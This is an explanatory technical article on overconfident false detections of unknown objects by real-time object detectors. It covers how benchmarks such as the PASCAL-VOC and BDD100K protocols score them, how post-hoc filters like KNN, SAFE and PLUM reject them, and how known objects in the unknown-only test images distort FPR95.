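# Out-of-distribution detection and overconfident false detections in real-time object detectors

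## What is an overconfident false detection, and how is it measured?

An object detector is a neural network that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each one and names its class from the fixed list it was trained on. BDD100K, a large collection of labelled street scenes used to train driving detectors, has ten classes: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. Suppose a car carries a detector trained on these classes, and a horse walks onto the road. None of the classes fits a horse, so the detector should not return a box for it. It may nevertheless return a box that fits the horse well, with the label "pedestrian" and a confidence of, say, 0.8. The software that plans braking and steering receives this box in the same form as a real pedestrian's box and cannot tell the two apart.

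Researchers have recorded many such cases. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a moose for which a detector trained on BDD100K produced a high-confidence detection. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a giraffe that a detector labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.96.

An object is *known* if its class is on the detector's training list (a *known class*) and *unknown* otherwise. The technical literature calls known objects in-distribution (ID) and unknown objects out-of-distribution (OoD). In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) call an overconfident false detection a *hallucination*. It occurs when a detector assigns a known class to an unknown object or to background, with enough confidence to report the detection. If a detector knows both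 dogs and cats and calls a dog a cat, that is an ordinary classification error, not a hallucination.

### From image to labelled box

A detector turns an image into a list of detections, each with a box (four coordinates), a class from the list of known classes, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The network produces hundreds or thousands of candidates, most with very low confidence, and discards those below a fixed *confidence threshold*. This threshold varies considerably between studies. Wu and colleagues keep the YOLO detectors' default of 0.25, while Lee and colleagues set theirs using images of known classes, which gives 0.5728 for one detector and 0.4006 for another. A lower threshold keeps more candidates, so a count of hallucinations means little without the threshold used.

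YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a one-stage detector, which means the network makes all its predictions in a single pass. At each position of a grid laid over the image, it predicts the coordinates of a box and a score for every class. The single pass makes YOLO fast enough to process images at the rate a camera captures them, which is what "real-time" means. Early YOLO versions also predict a separate *objectness* score for how strongly the detector treats a region as an object rather than background. Newer versions such as YOLOv10 no longer predict this score and treat a region as background when all its class scores are low.

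Faster R-CNN works in two stages. First, a region proposal network gives an objectness score to each box in a dense set of reference boxes and passes on the highest-scoring ones. It has no minimum score, so it passes on proposals even for an image of an empty wall. The second stage uses the image features inside each proposal to divide a total probability of 1 among the known classes and a "background" class.

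RT-DETR is a real-time detector built on the transformer, an architecture whose parts exchange information through a mechanism called attention. The detector picks a few hundred promising positions in the image and turns each into a query, a vector of numbers that represents one possible object. Several layers then refine the queries using the image features, and each query produces one box with a set of class scores.

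Despite their differences, all three designs follow the same logic, according to Wu and colleagues. The detector separates candidate objects from background before the choice of class matters. An unknown object becomes a hallucination when it looks enough like an object to pass the first step and a known class scores high enough to pass the second.

### Why an unknown object can score high

During training, the network adjusts its weights until its outputs match the labels for known objects and background in the training images. No horse is labeled "none of these" in those images, so training doesn't specify how the network should score a horse, and the scores it gives depend on weights tuned for other purposes.

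A softmax classifier can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. Take a classifier with three classes whose last layer gives an input the raw scores 2, 0 and 0. The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum, so the leading class gets e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or 0.79. Now take an input whose features lie three times as far out in the same direction. The last layer is linear, so (ignoring constant terms) the raw scores become 6, 0 and 0, and the probability of the leading class rises to 0.995, even though there may be no training example near this second input. Confidence rises because the input is further from the boundary between the classes, but that distance is a poor guide to whether the input belongs to any of them. In an illustration by Du and colleagues, a softmax classifier trained on three clusters of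 points in a plane is highly confident in wide regions that contain no data.

Many one-stage detectors score each class independently instead of using a softmax, so all the scores can be low at once. Unfamiliar inputs can still get high scores, however, since a raw score of 6 becomes a probability of 0.998.

It is less clear how far this argument applies to real images. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors most readily mistake an unknown object for a known class when the object resembles that class. Detectors have more trouble locating very different objects and are less likely to give them a known label. The argument from distance therefore shows only that high scores are possible far from the training data. Resemblance is probably the better explanation for the horse on the road, because a horse has legs and stands upright, and so looks more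 like a person than like some of the other nine classes.

Training on background does not teach a detector to reject every unknown object, even though detectors see an enormous amount of background and Faster R-CNN has a class for it. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) argue that the world contains an unlimited number of classes, that any dataset samples only a few of them, and that it is unrealistic to expect a network to reject objects of which it has seen no example. The network learns to ignore grass, trees and sky because they appear in the training images, but it has no such examples of an elephant that appears in none of them. Dhamija and colleagues also note that the usual Faster R-CNN software does not compare the background probability with the others when it decides what to report, because even on known objects the background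 probability can exceed that of the correct class.

Dhamija and colleagues also showed early on that very different detector designs share the problem. They took detectors trained only on the 20 classes of PASCAL-VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs, and ran them on images with elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which is among those classes. Faster R-CNN returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 and "horse" at 0.93. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with independent class scores, returned "cow" at 0.77. In another example, a detector returned "train" at 0.86 for a scene containing only background. YOLO's designers had presented its objectness score as the probability that a region holds a *known* object, but Dhamija and colleagues found that the score was also high on many unknown objects. They concluded that it measures something closer to "generic objectness", which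 matters for any remedy that relies on the score.

They also argued that the usual tests had concealed the problem. Those tests lower a detector's mark for every false detection, but they do not separate a false detection caused by an unknown object from one caused by a random texture, and their images contain too few unknown objects to put much strain on the detector. As a remedy Dhamija and colleagues proposed a measure called Wilderness Impact, which *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) writes as

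Wilderness Impact = (precision without unknown objects / precision with unknown objects) − 1.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct. If a detector makes 100 detections on images of known objects and 80 are correct, its precision is 0.80. If adding images of unknown objects produces 10 more detections, all of them wrong, precision drops to 80/110, or 0.727. Wilderness Impact is the first precision divided by the second, minus 1, which here is 0.1. The correct detections cancel out of the ratio, so the measure reduces to the number of false detections on unknown objects divided by the number of detections made without them, here 10/100. The measure is still in use. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) reports it with the detector set to find 80% of the known objects, along with the number of unknown objects that received a known class.

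### Filters, and the numbers used to grade them

Some methods leave the detector unchanged and add a *filter* after it. The filter scores how familiar the content of each detected box is and rejects the detection if the score is below a *filter threshold*. (Some papers, including that of Wu and colleagues, reverse the scale, so that a high score means unfamiliar.) A detection must therefore pass first the detector's confidence threshold and then the filter threshold.

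A filter can reject every hallucination by rejecting every detection, so a fair comparison requires all filters to keep the same share of detections on images of known classes. By convention, researchers set each filter's threshold so that this share is 95%. They then measure the share of detections that the filter still accepts on images that contain only unknown objects. This is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95), and lower is better.

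With small numbers it goes like this.

1. The detector runs on a set of known-class images and makes 1,000 detections. The filter scores all of them.
2. Sorted by score, the 50 least familiar fall below the line and the other 950 stay above it. Suppose the line comes out at a score of 0.30. That is now the filter threshold.
3. The same detector runs on a set of unknown-only images and makes 200 detections, every one a hallucination. The filter scores these as well.
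4. Of the 200, 110 score below 0.30 and the filter rejects them. The other 90 get through, so FPR95 is 90/200, or 45%.

A filter that assigned scores at random would accept 95% of both groups, so a useless filter scores 95% on this scale, and 45% is much better than it looks. The threshold depends only on the lower tail of the known scores, so a few strange detections there can move it.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the filter ranks a random detection from a known-class image as more familiar than a random detection from an unknown-only image. Suppose four known detections score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unknown ones score 0.75 and 0.3. All four known detections score above 0.3 and two score above 0.75, so the known detection scores higher in six of the eight pairs and AUROC is 0.75. Random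 scores give 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. Papers often report AUROC as a percentage.

Lee and colleagues define both measures using the rank of each detection on an unknown image, which is the share of known detections that score no higher than it does. AUROC is one minus the average rank, and FPR95 is the share of unknown detections whose rank is above 0.05. AUROC depends on the whole distribution of ranks, while FPR95 depends only on the share above that one low cutoff, so a filter can be better on one measure and worse on the other. In their comparison on a PASCAL-VOC detector, with unknown images from the MS-COCO collection, a small trained network called SAFE had an FPR95 of 51.07% and an AUROC of 78.61%. A nearest-neighbour filter had a worse FPR95, 60.28%, but a better AUROC, 84.74%. FPR95 is the more relevant measure for a system that has to run at the 95% setting.

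A separate metric, mean average precision (mAP), measures how well the detector still detects the known classes. A detection counts as correct when its class is right and its box overlaps the true box closely enough. For each class, average precision is the precision averaged as detections are added from the most to the least confident and more of the real objects are found. mAP is the mean of these averages over all known classes. The plain Faster R-CNN detectors in the comparison by Lee and colleagues score 48.55 on PASCAL-VOC and 31.24 on BDD100K, out of 100.

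### The standard benchmark

Since 2022, most papers on the subject have used the same test protocol, which Du and colleagues published with VOS, their method for training a detector on artificial outliers. It has one version for a detector of everyday objects and another for a driving detector. The image counts below come from Du and colleagues, and the detection counts from Lee and colleagues, who ran the plain Faster R-CNN released with the benchmark at the two confidence thresholds given earlier.

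| | PASCAL-VOC version | BDD100K version |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 20 | 10 |
| Training images | 16,551 | 69,853 |
| Known-class test images | 4,952 | 10,000 |
| Unknown-only images from MS-COCO | 930 | 1,880 |
| Unknown-only images from OpenImages | 1,761 | 1,761 |
| Detections on known-class test images | 17,155 | 206,339 |
| Detections on the MS-COCO images | 1,216 | 2,382 |
| Detections on the OpenImages images | 2,171 | 1,312 |

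MS-COCO and OpenImages are general photograph collections with many more classes than either training list. Du and colleagues selected images from them that contain no known class and checked the selection by hand. (Wu and colleagues count 1,852 images in the OpenImages set rather than 1,761, so not everyone may be using exactly the same files.)

Researchers train a detector on the known classes or use an existing one. They run it on the known-class test images and on the unknown-only images, and drop every detection below the confidence threshold. The filter then scores the remaining detections. To determine which ones the filter should keep, the benchmark labels every detection on a known-class image as correct and every detection on an unknown-only image as wrong. Researchers compute FPR95 and AUROC from the scores and these labels, so all the results depend on this labeling rule.

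Each box inherits the label of its image, and nobody checks what the box contains. If the detector reports a "car" in an unknown-only image, the benchmark records one error, whether the box contains a camel or the bare sand next to it. In a known-class image, a dog that the detector calls a "cat" counts as a detection the filter should keep, and so does a box around an unlisted animal at the edge of the photograph. This rule spares researchers from inspecting more than 200,000 boxes, and it is sound as long as the two sets of images are pure. However, Wu and colleagues and Montoya and colleagues both found that some unknown-only images contain known objects, so the benchmark counts a correct detection of a real car as a hallucination.

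The table lists 206,339 detections on BDD100K, so keeping 95% of them means rejecting about 10,300, or roughly one per driving image. That is more than four times the number of hallucinations the detector produces on the whole MS-COCO set. FPR95 does not reflect this difference because it uses proportions within each group, regardless of group size. On a real road, known objects vastly outnumber unknown ones such as horses, so a filter at the 95% setting would mostly reject real cars and pedestrians.

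Small differences in FPR95, such as a two-point gap, are also weak evidence that one method is better than another. With 1,216 detections, a value near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points if detections are independent, and more in practice, because detections in the same image tend to be right or wrong together. When Du and colleagues repeated their training three times, FPR95 on the MS-COCO images had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

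### A rate for the filter and a count for the whole system

FPR95 is calculated from the detector's detections, so it measures the filter's false positive rate but not how many hallucinations reached the filter. Wu and colleagues therefore report the number of detections that remain on unknown-only images after the detector and the filter, if there is one, have run.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the example above, 200 hallucinations reached the filter and 90 got through. If the detector were retrained to ignore most unknown objects, it might produce only 40 hallucinations on the same images. These would tend to be the hard cases, and the filter might accept 24 of them. FPR95 would then rise from 45% to 60%, which would look worse in a results table, even though the number of false boxes reaching the braking software would fall from 90 to 24.

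The figures for VOS show a similar effect in the other direction. On BDD100K with the MS-COCO images, Du and colleagues report an FPR95 of 60.06% for a plain detector with a common filter, the energy score, and 44.27% for VOS. They mention in an appendix that the VOS detector also draws 25% more boxes on unknown objects than the plain one. They do not specify which set of unknown images they used for this count, but if the figure holds for MS-COCO, then for every 100 boxes from the plain detector, of which 60 get past the filter, VOS draws 125, of which 55 get past. The improvement of nearly 16 points in FPR95 would then reduce the number of hallucinations by only about one-twelfth.

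FPR95 also leaves out images on which the detector finds nothing. Montoya and colleagues found that, on the standard benchmark, the plain Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K makes no detections on 59% of the OpenImages images and 45% of the MS-COCO images. For the same model trained on PASCAL-VOC, the shares are 27% and 36%. The published FPR95 for the BDD100K detector on OpenImages therefore describes only about two fifths of the images. Whether it is good that the detector finds nothing on the rest depends on the use. A raw count of false detections treats these images as successes because they receive no false label, but Montoya and colleagues point out that overlooking an unknown object can be as dangerous as mislabeling it.

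The raw count depends on how many images and unknown objects the test set contains, so counts from different test sets are not comparable. Montoya and colleagues propose dividing the count by the number of labelled unknown objects to address this. The count also depends on the confidence threshold, and a high threshold can make any detector look safe. A detector that returned no boxes would have a perfect count of zero, so Wu and colleagues also track mAP on the known classes.

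## How do filters reject detections of unknown objects?

A filter can compute its familiarity score from the detector's class scores or from its *features*, the lists of numbers in which the network's inner layers encode what the image contains. Researchers developed most of these filters for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and later applied them to detectors.

### Scores from the detector's outputs

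The simplest filter is maximum softmax probability (MSP). If z₁, …, z_K are the raw scores of the K known classes, then

MSP = max_c exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

MSP is low when no class scores clearly higher than the others. A camel that scores equally as "horse" and "cow" gets an MSP of at most 0.5, and the filter will probably reject it. A giraffe that scores far higher as "horse" than as anything else passes the filter. MSP is also close to the confidence that the detector used to decide whether to report the box, so it adds little information.

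The energy score adds up the evidence for all the classes:

Energy score = log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw class scores. Energy is the negative of this score, so familiar objects have low energy. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 therefore give the same maximum softmax probability (MSP), 0.79, as −3, −5 and −5, although the second set gives little evidence for any class. The energy score distinguishes the two cases, with values of 2.24 and −2.76. Energy does not help with inputs far from the training data. If such an input has raw scores of 6, 0 and 0 instead of 2, 0 and 0, its energy score is 6.00 instead of 2.24, so the filter treats it as more familiar.

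### Distances between features

Other filters compare the features of a new detection with those of known objects. The Mahalanobis filter computes the average feature vector μ_c of each known class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far features usually spread around their class average and in which directions. For a new feature vector f, the squared distance to the nearest class is

d² = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

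The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distance by the usual spread of each feature. If one feature typically varies by 4 and another by 0.5, a deviation of 2 is half a unit in the first and four units in the second. The filter rejects detections with a large d². It works well if the features of each class form a single oval cloud, but cars seen from the side and cars seen from behind may form two clouds, with the average in the empty space between them.

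The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) filter stores a bank of feature vectors from known objects, scales every vector to length 1, and scores a new detection by its distance to the k-th nearest vector in the bank. It makes no assumption about how the feature vectors of a class are distributed.

In a simplified example, a detector uses two features per box, a bank of four stored pedestrians, and k = 3. It labels two boxes "pedestrian". One contains a person and has features (12, 5), and the other contains a horse and has features (3, 4). Dividing each feature vector by its length, 13 for the person and 5 for the horse, gives (0.92, 0.38) and (0.60, 0.80).

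| Stored pedestrian | Distance to the person | Distance to the horse |
|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.00) | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| (0.80, 0.60) | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.86 | 0.36 |

The third-smallest distance is 0.39 for the person and 0.63 for the horse. Suppose 95% of detections on known-class images have a third-neighbour distance of at most 0.45. A filter with its threshold at 0.45 keeps the person and rejects the horse. With k = 1, a single unusual pedestrian in the bank could let a horse through, so researchers use larger values of k. Scaling vectors to length 1 also means that tripling a vector's length doesn't change its score, so the filter avoids the error that energy makes with distant inputs.

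*BAM* (2024), short for Box Abstraction Monitors, replaces the bank with a set of boxes in feature space, which are unrelated to the boxes drawn on the image. The method groups the feature vectors of known objects into clusters and records the lowest value l_j and the highest value u_j of each feature j within a cluster. A new vector f lies inside that cluster's box if

l_j ≤ f_j ≤ u_j for every feature j.

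The method then enlarges the boxes somewhat, so that known objects just outside the original boxes still count as familiar. A vector outside all the boxes counts as unknown, and its distance to the nearest box measures how unfamiliar it is. Side views and rear views of cars can have separate boxes with a gap between them. Checking a vector against a few boxes also takes less work than searching a large bank. However, a box ignores how features vary together. If tall objects in a cluster are always narrow, the box still includes a region for tall, wide objects, and an unknown object's vector can fall there.

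### SAFE: a small network that learns the score

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) trains a small neural network to compute the score. It uses features from the *backbone*, the part of a detector that turns pixels into features before the detector locates objects. In ResNet-50, a common backbone, SAFE uses four layers that combine a shortcut connection with batch normalisation. Shortcut connections help preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation rescales features using averages from the training data, so an unfamiliar input can produce abnormally large values. For each detection, SAFE joins the features inside the box from all four layers into one vector, which the small network turns into a score between 0 and 1.

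Training requires no unknown objects. Wilson and colleagues take an image x of known objects and make a disturbed copy

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the detector's training error and ε the strength of the disturbance. The formula shifts each pixel value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the error. The small network then learns to tell the features of an object in the clean image from those of the same object in the disturbed copy.

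On the PASCAL-VOC version of the standard benchmark, SAFE had an FPR95 of 20.06% with the OpenImages images and 47.40% with the MS-COCO images. Its FPR95 depended on which layers it used. With OpenImages, it rose to 26.73% when SAFE used all 60 convolutional layers, and averaged 66.10% with random sets of 16 layers that excluded the four chosen ones.

SAFE's network is trained on pixel disturbances, so its ability to recognise a camel as unknown is surprising. Checks by Lee and colleagues suggest that it often recognises which collection a photograph came from instead of judging the object. They placed boxes on empty background in both groups of images, where a filter that judges objects should have an AUROC of about 50%. SAFE's AUROC differed from 50% by up to 43.5 points. In another check, they took the known objects from MS-COCO photographs, so that known and unknown objects came from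 the same collection. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points from its benchmark value of 78.61% for this pairing, to roughly the 50% of random guessing. A filter can't rely on differences between collections on the road, where one camera records both the horse and the pedestrian.

### Why YOLO is harder

A classifier has one feature vector per image, so it is clear which features to score. Faster R-CNN comes close, because its second stage computes a vector from the features inside each proposal. YOLO has no such step, and it uses several grids of different resolution for objects of different sizes. The features at a grid position describe a patch of the image that may not match the box. For a distant pedestrian, the patch may be mostly road, while for a nearby truck, it may cover mainly one part of the vehicle. Features from different grids may also differ in number and meaning, so a KNN filter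 cannot simply store them all in one bank.

One option is to use a separate filter for each grid cell. The features would then be comparable, but each filter would have fewer training examples, and some cells may rarely contain a bus or a train. Another option is to cut out the features inside the final predicted box, as Faster R-CNN does with its proposals. Wu and colleagues did this with YOLOv10, but only to draw heat maps of what the detector responds to.

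YOLO scores each class independently, and for most boxes nearly all the raw scores are strongly negative. The energy score is then almost the same as the highest raw score. For example, if the best class has a raw score of 1 and the 19 others have −6, the energy score is 1.02. The detector has already used the highest raw score to decide which boxes to report, so the filter receives only boxes that have passed a test on nearly the same score.

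Results from Wu and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested filters on a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, using OpenImages for the unknown images. The energy filter had an FPR95 of 93.07%, and the filter based on the highest raw score had 92.20%, both barely better than the 95% expected from random guessing. Mahalanobis had 84.57% and MSP had 71.64%. Even the best filters, KNN at 53.76% and BAM at 53.06%, accepted more than half of the hallucinations.

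He, Wu and Bensalem had already adapted at least six classifier filters to YOLO detectors in 2024. Wu and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of the outcome. In their introduction, they report a substantial drop in performance compared with Faster R-CNN, but in their review of earlier work they report considerably better performance that was still "far from satisfactory". Both accounts support the conclusion that filters on YOLO leave a large share of hallucinations in place. Whether filters do better or worse on YOLO than on Faster R-CNN may depend on the filter. On Faster R-CNN, with the same pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 59.70% for energy and 60.76% for KNN. Energy was therefore far worse on YOLO and KNN somewhat better, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different confidence thresholds.

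### PLUM: comparing boxes of the same kind

Most filters apply one threshold to every box. Lee and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because the features of a known object change with the size of its box and with whether the edge of the image cuts it off. In their constructed example, small known boxes have an average distance of 10 from the training data and large ones an average of 0, while unknown objects of either size lie 2 units further out. A single threshold that keeps 95% of the known boxes must be 11.28. It rejects 10% of the small known boxes and accepts practically every large unknown object, since these have an average distance of only 2. Comparing all boxes together gives an AUROC of 71%, while comparing each box only with others of its own size gives 92% with the same distances.

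Their filter, PLUM, applies this idea to a frozen detector and needs no training.

1. It takes the output of the last backbone stage, which in ResNet-50 has 2,048 values at each position. It averages these over the inside of the box and scales the result to length 1.
2. It computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. The averages and the covariance come from the detector's own detections on training images, so PLUM needs no hand-drawn boxes.
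3. It assigns the box to one of eight groups. There are four size levels, with boundaries where the square root of the box's area is 112, 224 and 448 pixels, and each level has one group for boxes that touch the image border and one for boxes that do not.
4. Within the group, it fits a straight line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the box's area, and subtracts the prediction. This removes the remaining effect of size.
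5. It ranks the result S against the scores r₁, …, r_n of known boxes in the same group:

u = (1 + number of r_i ≤ S) / (n + 1).

PLUM rejects a box if its u is below 0.05. The giraffe that the detector called a "horse" with a confidence of 0.96 got a u of 0.002, while a real horse got 0.92. A u of 0.002 means that only one of 999 reference boxes scored as low as the giraffe's box.

The table shows results from Lee and colleagues on Faster R-CNN, with AUROC first and FPR95 in brackets, both in percent. VOS retrains the detector, while the other methods leave it unchanged.

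| Method | PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, MS-COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.20 (72.04) | 81.44 (74.57) | 75.85 (80.77) | 77.10 (79.04) |
| Energy | 83.55 (57.40) | 82.64 (59.70) | 77.47 (60.03) | 79.23 (55.95) |
| Mahalanobis | 57.98 (96.88) | 55.40 (97.56) | 88.09 (56.97) | 87.06 (59.45) |
| KNN | 84.74 (60.28) | 81.98 (60.76) | 90.11 (42.53) | 90.83 (39.41) |
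| SAFE | 78.61 (51.07) | 90.71 (24.04) | 92.02 (23.85) | 95.28 (13.95) |
| VOS | 89.61 (46.35) | 85.70 (54.44) | 86.50 (45.88) | 88.73 (37.00) |
| PLUM | 91.46 (44.16) | 94.50 (29.25) | 95.07 (24.35) | 97.51 (13.87) |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column. With unknown images from MS-COCO, it reaches 91.5% for the PASCAL-VOC detector and 95.1% for the BDD100K detector, and with OpenImages, 94.5% and 97.5%. Its lead in FPR95 is less consistent, with SAFE half a point better in one column and five points better in another, though SAFE's figures are probably due in large part to differences between the photo collections. These differences also affect PLUM somewhat. On empty background boxes, it had an AUROC of 73.5% for PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages, so part of its 94.5% there comes from the image rather than the object. In the other three pairings, its AUROC on background boxes stayed within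 six points of 50%, and taking the known objects from MS-COCO changed its AUROC by only 0.6 points.

The ordinary Mahalanobis filter does little better than chance on PASCAL-VOC. PLUM uses essentially the same distance but does much better because it measures it at a different layer and ranks it within groups. The ordinary filter uses the last layer before the class scores. Lee and colleagues argue that layers built only for the known classes need not preserve what makes an unknown object different. On PASCAL-VOC, averaged over both sets of unknown images, moving the distance to the last backbone stage raised AUROC by 15.7 points, and ranking within groups at the original layer raised it by 6.5. Making both changes raised it by 34.5 points.

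Grouping also changes which real objects the filter rejects by mistake. With the same backbone distance and a single threshold set to reject 5% of known boxes overall, the share rejected ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% across the eight groups on PASCAL-VOC, and from 0.0% to 36.6% on BDD100K. Small boxes and boxes at the image border were rejected most often. On a road, these include distant pedestrians and people just entering the camera's view. PLUM narrowed the ranges to 0.8–7.5% on PASCAL-VOC and 2.6–5.8% on BDD100K, but it still rejects about 5% of known objects overall.

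In theory, PLUM guarantees a rate of at most 5% in every group if the reference boxes and the new boxes are statistically interchangeable. This condition doesn't fully hold, because the reference boxes come from the detector's training images. The guarantee also covers only known objects and doesn't limit how many unknown ones get through. For example, a zebra got through because it looked enough like a horse.

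Lee and colleagues tested PLUM on Faster R-CNN and on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector. On Deformable DETR, it had the highest AUROC in three of the four pairings, but on BDD100K the grouping lowered AUROC from 95.8% to 94.4%. About a third of the detections on unknown-only images there touched the image border, compared with 2.7% of those on known-class images, so a filter with a single threshold did better by treating border contact as a sign of an unknown object. PLUM is designed not to use this cue, because known objects can also appear at the edge of an image. Deformable DETR has no proposals, so PLUM uses the features inside the final box. The same approach might work for YOLO, which the experiments did not include.

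### Running costs and larger models

Wu and colleagues report that the KNN filter takes an extra 0.30 milliseconds (ms), uses 4.0 MB of memory and makes 3,375.9 predictions per second. At that rate, each prediction takes 0.30 ms, so the reported time is probably for a single detection, not a whole image. Driving images in BDD100K have about 20 detections each, which would take about 6 ms if the filter processed them one after another and less if it processed them together. A camera that records 30 images per second leaves 33 ms for each, so a fast detector would have time to run the filter, but the added time is not negligible.

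Lee and colleagues do not report a running time for PLUM. PLUM reuses features that the detector already computes, but its covariance matrix has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, which take up about 34 MB in double precision.

Some newer filters use a second, much larger model that has learned far more classes than the detector and may therefore recognise the horse as a horse. Lee and colleagues cite two from 2026. Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt built SAM3-O2D2 on SAM 3, a large image model that they prompt with the names of object classes. Li, Motamedi and colleagues built UNI-OOD on a vision-language model, which relates images to text. Lee and colleagues don't include such filters in their comparison or report their speeds, so their paper doesn't show whether either can run in real time. The large model would have to run on the car's hardware and finish within whatever part of the 33 ms the detector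 leaves. If it can't, it could still be used afterwards to find hallucinations in footage recorded by the car.

All these filters act only after the detector has reported a box. A filter can relabel that box as "unknown" and keep the object's location, but it cannot recover an unknown object that the detector missed or change how many hallucinations the detector produces. Wu and colleagues placed a KNN filter after an unmodified YOLOv10 trained on BDD100K and ran both on about 1,000 images of unknown objects that resemble the known classes. The detector produced 701 hallucinations, and 363 remained after the filter. With the same detector and filter, only a stricter filter threshold could lower that number, and it would also reject more real cars and pedestrians.

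## What happens when the test images contain known objects?

Some images in the standard benchmark's unknown-only set contain known objects, such as a parked car behind a camel. If a driving detector correctly reports the car and the filter keeps the box, both have worked as intended, but the benchmark counts the box as a hallucination that the filter missed.

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, call a known object in an unknown-only image a *Type 1* error. This is unrelated to the "type I error" of statistics, which is a false alarm. Their paper is the conference version of the study by Wu and colleagues, and it shows examples of benchmark images that contain cars. It also describes the reverse error, unknown objects in the known-class images, which affects the filter threshold.

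### How many false errors to expect

Suppose an unknown-only image contains n known objects and the detector finds each of them with probability α. Lemma 1 of He and colleagues states that the expected number of spurious hallucinations is

α · n.

The proof is that each known object adds α errors on average, and the average for the whole image is the sum of these. In an image with four cars, a detector that finds 80% of cars gets 3.2 spurious errors on average and one that finds 50% gets 2, so the better detector scores worse.

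He and colleagues state the lemma for a detector and a filter together, but their result leaves out the filter's effect. They define a hallucination as a box that the filter lets through, and a filter at the usual setting rejects about 5% of known objects. If K is the share of known objects that the filter keeps, the expected number of hallucinations is K · α · n. With K = 0.95, the 3.2 errors become 3.04, so the omission matters little, and for a detector without a filter the lemma is exact. However, K could be well below 0.95, because researchers set the filter threshold on the known-class images, and a filter developed using only cars in driving footage may reject a car in a holiday photograph.

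The lemma applies directly to raw counts of hallucinations. Suppose a test set contains 220 stray known objects. Detector A makes 1,450 genuine hallucinations and finds 90% of the stray objects, for a total count of 1,648. Detector B makes 1,500 genuine hallucinations but finds only 60% of the stray objects, for a total count of 1,632. B appears safer, although it hallucinates more and misses more real objects. For the same reason, if a training method makes a detector report fewer boxes, each stray object the detector stops finding is counted as one fewer hallucination.

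### The audit of the OpenImages set

To estimate how common the error is, He and colleagues ran a detector that was trained on OpenImages V7 and recognises more than 500 classes on the benchmark's OpenImages set. It found objects from the known classes in 104 of the 1,852 images (5.62%), with 220 such objects in total. The researchers then computed FPR95 with and without those 104 images.

| | PASCAL-VOC detector | BDD100K detector |
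|---|---|---|
| Known objects as a share of all detections | 12.75% | 13.77% |
| Increase in FPR95 due to the flagged images | 9.85 points | 5.58 points |

The share of detections is more than twice the share of images because the flagged images contain about two known objects each, while the tested detectors average fewer than one box per image. If each percentage is 220 divided by the number of detections, the PASCAL-VOC detector made about 1,725 detections and the BDD100K detector made about 1,598.

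The abstract of the extended version by Wu and colleagues overstates the finding as "up to 13% of objects in the OoD test sets". The 13% is a share of the objects that the tested detectors report, and the images also contain many unknown objects that they do not detect.

Auditing with a detector is fast and repeatable, but this detector makes mistakes too. It can miss a small car in the background, which makes the estimate too low, or mistake a toy for a car, which makes it too high. Its long class list should help with the second problem, since a detector that has a class for camels is less likely to assign a camel to one of the known classes. He and colleagues do not report a manual check of the 104 images.

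### Do the reported figures fit together?

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, predicts how much the stray objects should raise FPR95. Let π be the share of detections on unknown-only images that are really known objects, and let F be the filter's true FPR95, measured on hallucinations alone. The filter keeps about 95% of the known objects and a share F of the hallucinations, so

measured FPR95 = 0.95π + (1 − π)F.

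Subtracting F gives

inflation = π(0.95 − F).

The inflation in measured FPR95 grows from zero for a filter that accepts boxes at random (F = 0.95) to its maximum for a perfect filter (F = 0). With π at 12.75%, a perfect filter would have a measured FPR95 of 12.1% even though it rejected every hallucination.

For BDD100K, the formula agrees with the audit. An inflation of 5.58 points with π = 0.1377 requires F ≈ 0.54. That is close to what He and colleagues measured when they ran a KNN filter after the same kind of detector on their two replacement test sets, from which they had removed known objects. The filter accepted 52% of the hallucinations on one set and 56% on the other.

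The PASCAL-VOC inflation of 9.85 points does not fit the formula. With π = 0.1275, it requires F ≈ 0.18, so the filter would have to reject more than four fifths of the hallucinations. No filter in the paper comes close to that rate. On PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages, the lowest FPR95 is 53%, or 45% after He and colleagues removed unusual known objects from the known-class images. On the replacement test sets, the KNN filter accepted 40% and 47% of the hallucinations, and with those values the formula predicts an inflation of only 6 to 7 points. He and colleagues do not name the filter behind the inflation figures, but averaging over several filters would not explain the gap, because the weaker ones have almost no inflation.

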